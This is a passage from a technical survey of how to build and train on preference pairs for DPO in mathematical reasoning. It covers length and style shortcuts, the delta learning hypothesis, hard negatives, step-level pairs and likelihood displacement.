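where P_w(t) and P_l(t) are the probabilities of the token at its place in the right and the wrong trace. The score is simply the smaller probability divided by the larger. If the model gives "24" a probability of 0.9 in one trace and 0.45 in the other, the token scores 0.5. PCPO adds up these scores, divides the sum by the length of the wrong trace, and picks the right trace with the highest result.

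In one PCPO example, correct solution a and incorrect solution c followed one pattern, while correct solution b and incorrect solution d followed another. The pairs with matching patterns scored 0.791 and 0.793, and the mixed pairs scored 0.525 and 0.559, so PCPO paired a with c and b with d. Random matching would produce these pairs only half the time.

The effect on accuracy was modest. After two rounds of plain DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PCPO's pairs gave 81.9% on GSM8K and 31.8% on MATH-500, while pairs built by the rule of Pang and colleagues gave 81.7% and 30.0%. The difference on MATH-500 is nine problems. PCPO's own loss, which gives more weight to high-scoring pairs, raised the results to 82.8% and 33.2%. Scoring added about 15% to the computing time. For half of the final pairs, choosing the nearest partner by edit distance alone would have given the same pair.

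PCPO may also introduce a bias toward long correct traces, because it divides by the length of the incorrect trace only. A longer correct trace has more chances to match tokens and isn't penalised for the text that doesn't match.

### Every difference counts

The DPO loss has no separate term for correctness, so any change that makes the chosen trace more probable relative to the rejected one lowers the loss. If wrong traces tend to be longer, use more headings, switch language or stop before giving an answer, the model can reduce the loss by avoiding those features without getting better at mathematics.

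Suppose a model's five right traces for a problem are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 150 tokens long, and its five wrong ones are 75, 110, 130, 160 and 200. The right trace is shorter in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so a rule that always prefers the shorter trace would label 80% of the pairs correctly.

DPO can pick up this rule easily because it sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a trace. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The log-ratio is then −0.9 for the average right trace, which has 90 tokens, and −1.35 for the average wrong trace, which has 135. At β = 0.1 the margin rises from 0 to 0.045, although the model has learned nothing about the problem. Some versions of DPO divide each log-ratio by the length of the trace. Both traces would then score −0.01 and the margin would stay at 0, so this shortcut would not work.

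### How much longer wrong traces are

Wrong traces are longer on average in every set of measurements below. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten traces per problem from two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained to reason at length. *R²PO* (2026) reports lengths on 100 GSM8K problems for a model that writes much shorter solutions.

| Model and problems | Right traces (tokens) | Wrong traces (tokens) |
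|---|---|---|
| *R²PO* base model, GSM8K | 212 | 281 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill, GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

These averages mix easy and hard problems. Hard problems lead to longer traces and more wrong answers, so wrong traces would be longer on average even if length and correctness were unrelated within each problem. A preference pair compares traces for the same problem, so the relevant gap is the one within problems. *ShorterBetter* (2025) measured it by sampling ten traces for each of 150 problems and keeping the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong traces were on average 5,541 tokens longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for a 7-billion-parameter one.

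Truncation accounts for part of the gap. A trace that reaches the length limit before stating its answer normally fails the answer check, however good its reasoning. Su and colleagues set the limit at about 8,000 tokens, and their wrong traces averaged more than 6,000, which suggests that many hit the limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that traces near a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. But among traces that finished, longer ones were also wrong more often, so dropping truncated traces would narrow the gap without closing it.

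When Su and colleagues sorted the ten traces for each problem by length, accuracy peaked somewhere between the shortest and the fourth shortest, depending on the model and the dataset, so the shortest trace is not always the best. A model that learned only to be brief would eventually leave out necessary steps.

### What training does with a surface difference

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) shows that DPO can strongly amplify a small difference in format. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response before training, and 81.1 after training on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two. By then it was making almost every word a heading. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

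Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered the number to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO instead pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far beyond either one. A slight but consistent difference in length between chosen and rejected traces could have a similarly large effect.

Su and colleagues trained a model to prefer shorter traces without checking any answers. Its traces became much shorter, while accuracy stayed fairly high. Most of the reduction came from wrong traces, but correct ones also shrank by 10% to 25%. So shorter solutions from a model trained on answer-checked pairs are not, on their own, evidence that it reasons better. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) found that data from the same source led to different results when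 only the response lengths differed.

Sometimes the extra difference is intentional. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both traces in a pair reach the correct answer. The chosen trace is a condensed rewrite that keeps the key steps shared by several correct traces, and the rejected trace is one of the longer originals. The model improved more on logic and medical exam questions than on mathematics. These gains could not have come from differences in the final answer, since both traces in each pair had the same one.

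### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues used the headings to test a broader idea, the delta learning hypothesis. It holds that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if it can already write a response as good as the better one.

They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, with no judge and no answer check. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2% to 63.4%. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0%. In another run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen responses and a 1-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. The trained model's GSM8K accuracy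 rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 75.7%.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. There, a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity α to the true direction. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher, with similarity α_c, and away from the worse one, with similarity α_r. The student, with similarity α_0, improves if

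$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where n measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so n is usually close to 0. Both teachers can be worse than the student, since only the gap between them appears in the formula. But the left side shrinks as the student improves. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, it is 0.072 for a student at 0.8 and about 0.02 for one at 0.95.

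When the preferred response always comes from one model and the rejected response from another, the pairs also reflect all the differences in style between the two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that these differences can cancel the benefit of training on the pairs. Preference data from many models, ranked by a judge model, improved OLMo2-1B-SFT by an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks. With data from a single larger and a single smaller model, the average change was −0.14 points.

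They give a formula for how well one surface feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones, and the two responses are independent, a rule based on that feature alone is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

More data does not reduce this bias, because every pair comes from the same two models. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. Responses from two OLMo 2 models had almost no gap in length, but a classifier could still tell the chosen from the rejected by formatting, such as bold text and heading marks.

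Curci and colleagues divided log-ratios by length, but this correction did not protect against differences in style. They did not remove the style features and retrain, so the evidence linking those features to poor performance is indirect. Drawing responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models they trained.

### *Decomposing the Delta*

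Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on reasoning and asked how much the correctness of the answers contributes. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems with DPO and evaluated it on seven mathematics benchmarks and on science and code.

The first comparison used two sets of preference pairs. One set paired correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones, labelled by checking the final answer. The other paired chosen traces from the 7-billion-parameter model s1-7B with rejected traces from the smaller s1-3B, without checking any answers. Both sets improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics by about the same amount, while ordinary fine-tuning on the s1-7B traces made the model's mathematics worse.

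The unchecked pairs still carried information about correctness, because the larger model is right more often. On MATH, s1-7B, which wrote the chosen traces, scores 80%, and s1-3B, which wrote the rejected ones, scores 61%. If their successes were independent, only the chosen trace would be right in 31% of pairs, and only the rejected trace in 12%. Using stronger models for the chosen traces, up to 49 billion parameters, made little difference to mathematics results but steadily improved results in science and code.

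The second experiment varied correctness directly. Lee and colleagues sampled traces from Nemotron-4B for 3,500 problems and built four training sets from the same problems: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. Nemotron-8B's average on mathematics was about 71.1% before training, and all four sets raised it, including the one that preferred wrong traces to right ones. Right over wrong gave the best result, 73.0%, and wrong over wrong the worst, 71.9%.

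On science questions, the order was slightly different.

| Chosen trace | Rejected trace | Science average |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63% |

The two sets whose rejected traces were wrong did slightly better than the others, which may mean that learning to avoid bad reasoning transfers more easily than learning to imitate good solutions. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to what the model learns but doesn't dominate it, and that much of the remaining signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

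To find out which aspects of quality matter, researchers had a judge model rate traces from 1 to 5 on faithful use of the given facts, sensible overall strategy, step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before), accurate calculation and lack of filler. The pairs came from s1-32B and s1-3B. Training on the 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in one of these qualities improved accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 on the harder ones. With 5,000 selected pairs, the model did about as well as with all 16,500.

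Step coherence was the most consistently useful quality to select by. However, 87% of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for strategy, so the experiment can hardly separate the effects of the two qualities. The selection also requires a judge model, which answer-checked pairs normally don't need.

### How far the small gaps can be trusted

The scores from the four training sets differ by so little that a few problems could explain the differences. Nemotron-8B's starting score of 71.1% is the plain average of its scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, two of which are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. Solving two or three more problems on one AIME would raise the average by about 1.1 points, which is the gap between the best and worst sets.

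Nemotron-8B also had little room to improve on several benchmarks, since it already scored 91.2% on MATH and 93.3% on the 2023 AMC math competition. Under Geng and colleagues' formula, a stronger student gains less from the same pairs. The rejected traces contained the mistakes of Nemotron-4B, which wrote them, and Nemotron-8B might never make some of those mistakes. Lee and colleagues also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a fourteenth of Pang and colleagues' rate. The runs are not directly comparable, but such small updates may have limited the labels' effect.

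It is also hard to explain why all four sets helped. If preferring right traces to wrong ones helps because of the difference between them, preferring wrong to right should hurt, as reversed pairs did for Geng and colleagues. Pairs of right traces from the same model, placed in random order, have no consistent difference, so their updates should roughly cancel. Some of the improvement therefore probably did not depend on which trace was chosen. Lee and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run, which may explain part of it, because a trained model then had several chances to score well while the untrained model had one.

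The experiment shows that a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the labels. A developer can test this by training a second model on the same pairs with the labels reversed or shuffled. The experiment does not show that answer checks are unnecessary in the more common case, where a weaker model learns from its own traces and has more room to improve.

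### Hard negatives

A wrong trace that looks nearly right is called a hard negative. It leaves fewer surface differences for the model to exploit and more often contains a mistake the model is prone to. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, compared hard negatives with randomly matched traces. A program scored each trace on six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and faulty algebra. They chose rejected traces in which the model was confident and that were close to a good solution but contained a clear flaw.

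| Starting model | Benchmark | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned on MetaMathQA | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH for all three models, while hard negatives raised it. But Lu and colleagues also gave more weight to some of the hard-negative pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the selection. Their program compares each trace with a reference solution step by step, so it needs more than a stored final answer. Pairing each wrong trace with the nearest right one by edit distance approximates this selection using only the traces.

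### Controlling for surface features

The simplest control for length is to pair traces of similar length. In the earlier example, a developer could pair the 80-token right trace with the 75-token wrong one, 90 with 110, and 150 with 130. The right traces in these pairs average 107 tokens and the wrong ones 105, and the right trace is shorter in only one of the three pairs. This leaves two right and two wrong traces unused. Matching also removes some useful information, since a wrong trace may be long because the model went wrong and kept trying. A looser control is to set one maximum length for both sides and discard every truncated trace.

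The answer check itself creates differences in format. If the checker requires a boxed answer, all chosen traces have a box. If 30% of the rejected traces lack one, the formula of Curci and colleagues gives 65% accuracy for a rule based only on the box. Using only wrong traces that state an answer in the required form removes this difference. Similarly, if a bilingual model makes more mistakes when it reasons in Chinese, pairing Chinese traces only with other Chinese traces prevents it from learning simply to avoid Chinese.

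Solutions of a kind that appears only on the chosen side, such as Pang and colleagues' human-written ones or PACE's corrected ones, also let the model distinguish chosen from rejected solutions without relying on correctness. A developer can leave them out when the model has correct traces of its own.

A simple classifier can find the differences that remain. The developer records surface features of each trace, such as its length, headings, bold text, boxes and language, and trains a logistic regression to predict from these features alone whether the trace was chosen. All traces for one problem must go into either the training data or the test data. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen trace above a random rejected one, so 0.5 is chance. For two pairs of models, Curci and colleagues measured 0.83 and 1.00 with eleven style features, even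 without length. They also note that opposite differences in two subjects can cancel when the subjects are pooled, so testing algebra and geometry separately is safer.

After training, the developer can divide held-out pairs into those with a shorter chosen trace and those with a longer one. A model that ranks the first group much more accurately than the second is probably relying on length. The developer can't detect this from overall ranking accuracy. In the experiments of Curci and colleagues, overall accuracy was about 27 points higher on data from a single pair of models than on the more varied data, but the models trained on the single-pair data did worse on benchmarks.

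## Comparing single steps instead of whole solutions

Even when the two traces in a preference pair match in length and layout, DPO applies one label to every step of each trace. Suppose Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, at 2 dollars each. She spends a quarter of the money on materials and divides the rest equally among three friends. How much does each friend get? A model writes:

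> 1. In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips.
> 2. Over both months she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips.
> 3. At 2 dollars each, they brought in 72 × 2 = 144 dollars.
> 4. A quarter of 144 is 36, so she has 144 + 36 = 180 dollars left.
> 5. Each friend gets 180 / 3 = 60 dollars.

Step four adds the cost of the materials instead of subtracting it. The right answer is 108 / 3 = 36 dollars, so the trace fails the answer check. The first three steps are correct, and step five correctly divides the wrong amount. If this trace is the rejected one, DPO lowers the probability of all five steps. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which steps caused the wrong answer.

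Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-DPO* that this problem limits DPO in mathematics, because the first error in a wrong solution often comes midway, after correct steps. The steps after the error may not deserve to be penalised either. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Self-Explore* that penalising reasoning that follows logically from a mistake could make the model's writing less coherent.

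The DPO loss suggests a remedy. The log-ratio of a trace is a sum over its steps s₁ to sₙ:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i|x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{ref}(s_i|x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

If the chosen and rejected traces open with the same three steps, word for word, the terms for those steps cancel in the margin, and the loss depends only on the steps after them. Separately sampled traces seldom open identically, so a developer has to create such pairs deliberately.

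### Estimating the chance of success after each step

An answer checker can help locate the error even though it checks only final answers. The developer gives the model the problem and the first k steps, has it finish the solution several times, and calculates the share of continuations that end in the right answer. This share estimates the partial solution's value, which is the probability that this model will succeed from there. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used an early form of this method to label steps for a reward model without human annotators.

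Suppose 7 of 10 continuations succeed after step three and 1 of 10 after step four. Step four lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change, here −0.6, the step's advantage. The one success after step four could be a continuation in which the model corrected the mistake.

With K continuations, an estimated value V has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K), which is 0.14 for the first estimate and 0.09 for the second. The standard error of the difference is 0.17, so the true drop probably lies between 0.26 and 0.94. Ten continuations are enough to show that step four is harmful. But for a drop from 0.7 to 0.5, the standard error would be 0.21, slightly more than the drop. The developer would need about 46 continuations per step to make the drop twice its standard error.

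*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) deals with this noise by discarding close comparisons. For each problem, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes 8 candidate strategies and 24 continuations of each. A filter drops pairs of strategies whose difference in success could be due to chance, and a judge model then rejects 9% of the remaining pairs.

The sampling takes a lot of computation. In the example, examining one wrong solution requires ten continuations after each of its first four steps. Those 40 continuations contain 100 steps of new text, as much as 20 complete solutions. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that sampling 8 continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 processor-hours on A100s, equivalent to 960 days on one processor.

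Binary search reduces the number of tests. The developer tests the middle of the trace first, then searches the later half if continuations from there still succeed and the earlier half if they don't. A 16-step trace needs about four tests instead of 16. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits this idea to a method called OmegaPRM. Using a smaller model to write the continuations also saves time. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned on the same data produced pairs much faster and with comparable quality, since a pair needs only the right ranking of two steps, not their exact values.

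### A low chance of success is not proof of an error

More samples can't remove every mistake, because a step's value depends on what the model does afterwards. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared continuation-based labels with human labels for each step. They counted a step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer, so step four in the example would pass. The two sets of labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations.

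*SCAN* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to the limits of the model that finishes the solutions, which can fail even after a good step. A stronger model fails less often but also corrects more bad steps. Xie and colleagues found that neither larger models nor more samples solved the problem. When a judge model discounted continuations that had explicitly corrected the step, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that training on continuation labels also produced a worse error detector than training on labels from a judge model or from people, even though the dataset with continuation labels was the largest.

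These results count against using step values to train a reward model to recognise valid reasoning. They matter less for preference pairs, which are meant to make right answers more likely. If a model nearly always fails after a certain valid step, it may do better with a different one. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives this view some theoretical support by proving that the advantages computed from any model's continuations can serve as an optimal reward for steps. However, a wrong step still gets a high value if the model usually repairs it, so this method, like the answer check, misses faulty reasoning in traces that reach the right answer.

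### Building pairs around the faulty step

Hwang and colleagues sample four continuations after each step of a wrong trace to find the "first pit", the first step from which none of the four reaches the correct answer. The new pair's prompt is the problem plus the steps before the pit. The rejected response is the pit alone, and the chosen response is a complete correct continuation of that prompt. In the example, both responses would start after step three. The rejected one would be the sentence with 144 + 36, and the chosen one would subtract 36 and continue to the right answer.

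Testing a step with only four continuations is imprecise. If the true chance of success after step four is 0.1, all four continuations fail 66% of the time, so the test misses the error in about a third of cases. If the model's pass rate on a problem is only 0.1, the test also flags a sound first step 66% of the time. With 32 continuations instead of four, the average index of the pit on MATH rose from 1.86 to 3.13, but a Mistral-7B model trained on the resulting pairs was no more accurate. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a step may be worth discouraging even if the model can sometimes succeed from it.

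They also varied what each side of the pair contained, using a DeepSeek-Math model.

| Chosen side | Rejected side | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct trace | Whole wrong trace | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Full correct continuation | Faulty step only | 78.5% | 37.7% |
| Full correct continuation | Faulty step and all later ones | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Next correct step only | Faulty step only | 75.7% | 35.8% |

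Not penalizing the steps after the error helped, as predicted. But the best version also has the largest difference in length between the two sides of each pair, and the experiment did not control for that.

*Step-Controlled DPO* works in the opposite direction, starting from a correct trace. It keeps the opening up to a random step and has the model generate continuations from there until one ends in a wrong answer. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, to at most 1.4. The gradual rise avoids garbled text. The correct ending becomes the chosen side of the pair and the failed continuation becomes the rejected side, and the loss ignores the shared opening. The rest of the training data consists of ordinary whole-trace pairs.

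This method needs only one failed continuation per pair, so it takes much less computation than estimating values. If the opening is sound, the error lies somewhere after the branch, though the method doesn't identify the exact step. In a manual check of 87 correct traces for GSM8K and MATH problems, only 2 of 369 steps contained errors. However, some of the mistakes may be artefacts of the high temperature.

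Comparing single steps gave higher accuracy on MATH than whole-trace DPO with about the same amount of data. Accuracy was 47.7% instead of 45.7% for one Mistral-7B model, 29.3% instead of 29.0% for a second and 43.3% instead of 41.1% for a third. The third model reached 42.9% with a smaller set of whole-trace pairs, so most of its gain came from avoiding the harm done by the extra pairs.

Step-DPO uses the final-answer check to select wrong traces, but not to locate the errors in them. A person or GPT-4 reads each trace from the beginning and marks the first faulty step. The model being trained continues from just before that step, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right final answer becomes the chosen side of the pair. A person or GPT-4 may also remove chosen steps that are themselves wrong. The method therefore relies on an outside judge of reasoning, although nobody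 has to write a correction.

Lai and colleagues used 5,000 pairs to raise a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.1% on MATH, while whole-trace DPO reached 62.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.8% to 55.8%, compared with 55.0% for whole-trace DPO. When GPT-4 wrote the replacement steps, the smaller model reached only 55.1%, probably because another model's wording was harder for it to learn.

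*InT* (2026) replaces the outside judge with the model itself. The model compares its trace with a reference solution and proposes a correction to one step. The method requires a full written solution for each problem, while continuation methods need only the final answer.

### Spurious steps and the eightfold result

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) provided the main early evidence that step-level pairs can correct a fault in training on correct traces alone, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on growing amounts of this data. They then had the fine-tuned models solve the same problems. Training on the correct traces from this step worked as well as doubling the original data.

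When they kept adding correct traces for a fixed set of problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They attribute this to spurious steps in some correct traces, which are wrong or irrelevant but did not prevent the right answer. In one example, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet, and her relatives give her 45 dollars more. The model writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, but does not use this figure and correctly finds that she is 5 dollars short. Training on this trace teaches the model to write such useless steps, and on a new problem it may use their results.

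To test this, Setlur and colleagues took steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer and inserted them into traces that still ended correctly. A model trained on these traces did worse than the model that had written them, and often produced more such steps. Training with step-level pairs then raised its accuracy by more than 6 points.

To build the pairs, they sampled eight wrong traces per problem and estimated each step's value as the chance that at least one of five continuations from it reaches the right answer. If a single continuation succeeds with probability q, the value is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, so the chances of 0.7 and 0.1 in the example become 0.998 and 0.41. The measure therefore mainly penalizes steps from which the model can't recover. They cut each wrong trace off after the first step with the lowest value and used it as the rejected side. They follow the scheme of Hwang and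 colleagues, in which both sides start from the same opening, but their printed algorithm pairs the shortened trace with a complete correct solution.

Their theory does assume a shared opening. If the chosen next step is also drawn with a probability that depends on its advantage over the rejected one, DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i|x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\exp\left(\frac{A_i}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

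where A_i is the advantage of step i. At β = 0.1, a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has a weight of 1, one that raises it by 0.1 has a weight of 2.7, and step four in the example has a weight of about 0.003. Training on correct traces alone gives every step a weight of 1, including the spurious ones.

Training on the step-level pairs matched the accuracy that fine-tuning on GPT-4 and Gemini data alone would have reached with eight times as much of that data. The eightfold figure is therefore a saving in synthetic problems and solutions, not a gain in accuracy, and it leaves out the computation used to generate the continuations. The error rate fell slowly as the data grew, in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH for a dataset of size D. By these curves, eight times the data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so an error rate of 50% on MATH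 would fall to about 45%.

Whole-trace DPO did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from, even after Setlur and colleagues adjusted β. Pairing the least similar traces helped somewhat. Adding pairs in which the rejected option was a spurious step from a correct trace lowered errors on MATH further at every dataset size.

The method depends on spurious steps having low values. If the model has already learned to succeed despite a spurious step, most of its continuations from that step reach the correct answer, so the step gets a high value and training reinforces it. In a toy task of finding paths through a graph, step-level DPO improved a model that had been trained briefly but did not improve one that had memorised its training data.

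### MARGE, and when whole traces are enough

MARGE, a method by Gao and colleagues, restarts the model partway through existing traces instead of searching for a faulty step. Its DPO version pairs one right continuation with one wrong continuation at every intermediate step, except where nearly all continuations succeed or nearly all fail. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, this reached 59.9% on MATH, compared with 57.2% for whole-trace DPO at its best data size and 57.8% for a released Step-DPO model. With 64 attempts per problem on MATH-500, it led whole-trace DPO by a similar margin, 66.8% to 63.4%. The advantage appeared from the third reasoning step onward, where pairs sampled from the beginning seldom share the same earlier steps.

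But GRPO also reached 59.9% on MATH in the same comparison, even though it gives every token in a trace the same credit, as *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) points out. *VinePPO* (2024) brought values estimated from continuations into online training, which avoided the bias of the learned value predictions that PPO normally uses.

Whole-trace labels can work because misplaced credit averages out over many traces. Suppose the correct halving in step one appears in 90% of right traces and 80% of wrong ones, while the faulty addition appears in no right traces and 30% of wrong ones. With random pairing, the halving appears slightly more often on the chosen side than on the rejected side, so DPO raises its probability a little and lowers the probability of the addition. In general, DPO makes a step more likely if traces containing it succeed more often than average, which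 is the same information that continuations provide. The information is noisier for later steps, because few traces reach the same point by the same route.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* makes a related formal argument. If the data covers the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes takes more data than learning from steps by a factor that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. That factor can still be large, since if it were the square of the number of steps, it would be 25 for five steps and 2,500 for fifty.

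Whole-trace pairs are therefore a reasonable choice when solutions are short and each problem has many fresh traces. Step-level pairs are more likely to be worth the extra work when solutions are long, the set of problems is fixed, and adding more whole-trace pairs has begun to lower accuracy. Before deciding, a developer can take a few dozen wrong traces and estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from each step. If that chance usually drops sharply at the first or second step, whole-trace pairs would penalize few valid steps.

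Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a reader can often check a step on its own. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that this is rarely possible when a model acts through tools, because the value of a search query depends on results that nobody has seen yet. Step-DPO's way of finding the error is therefore hard to apply to tool use. Continuations avoid this problem only if the developer can return the tools and their data to the same state before each attempt.

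## Training on the pairs without making good solutions less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, whether a pair compares whole traces or single steps. Log-ratios of −5 for the correct solution and −10 for the wrong one therefore give the same loss as the +2 and −3 in the first section's example. But at −5 and −10, training has cut the probability of the correct solution to about 1/148 of its starting value, and that of the wrong one to about 1/22,000.

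Lowering the wrong trace's probability is also the easier way to widen the gap. If the tokens of a 100-token correct trace have a typical probability of 0.9, the trace's log-probability is about −10.5. Training can raise it by at most 10.5, because log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, but can lower the wrong trace's log-probability without limit. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that training takes this easier route, and that DPO therefore suits reasoning poorly. A story only has to be better than another story, but a model solving a mathematics problem has to become more likely to write a correct solution. In the paper's DPO runs, the log-ratio of chosen traces stopped growing late in training while that of rejected traces fell sharply.

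Training often makes the chosen response less probable. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), nearly all chosen summaries in a large dataset became less probable as DPO training went on. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on data the model had not trained on.

### Why the chosen trace loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

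The cause is that both traces depend on the same parameters. Let s_w be the gradient of the chosen trace's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it fastest, and s_l the same for the rejected trace. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that when a model trains on one pair in very small steps, the chosen trace's log-probability changes at the rate

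$$d_w\,\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - d_l\,\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$$

where d_w and d_l are the weights that the loss puts on raising the chosen trace and lowering the rejected one. The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. Plain DPO gives both sides the same weight, so the chosen trace falls whenever the inner product exceeds ‖s_w‖².

Suppose the gradients s_w and s_l have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If they are equally long, the chosen trace's log-probability still rises, but at a tenth of the rate it would without the rejected trace. If s_l is 1.5 times as long as s_w, the chosen trace's log-probability falls, changing at a rate of 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 in units of ‖s_w‖² times the common weight. The rejected trace's log-probability falls faster, at −0.9, so the margin keeps growing and the loss keeps decreasing.

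Traces that share much of their text tend to have similar gradients. Both solutions to the clips problem contain 48 / 2 = 24, and lowering the probability of that calculation in one also makes it less likely in the other. This interference comes from similar text that appears after the traces first differ. An opening that they share word for word does no harm, because its terms cancel.

Pal and colleagues, who described the problem in 2024, suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it. Razin and colleagues tested this on general preference data and found that edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement. A score based on the model's hidden embeddings did. These are the lists of numbers that represent the text so far, just before the model predicts the next token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these embeddings over the two responses, the score is

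$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

which has the same form as the condition on the gradients. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets they gained some. So similarity matters, but similarity as the model represents it, which a count of matching characters measures badly.

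Length also affects the score. For Llama-3-8B, almost all inner products between embeddings were positive. If they were all positive and equal, the score would be positive exactly when the rejected response was longer than the chosen one. Wrong solutions in mathematics are usually longer, so answer-checked pairs are probably prone to displacement, and matching the chosen and rejected traces by length should reduce it.

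### Where the probability goes

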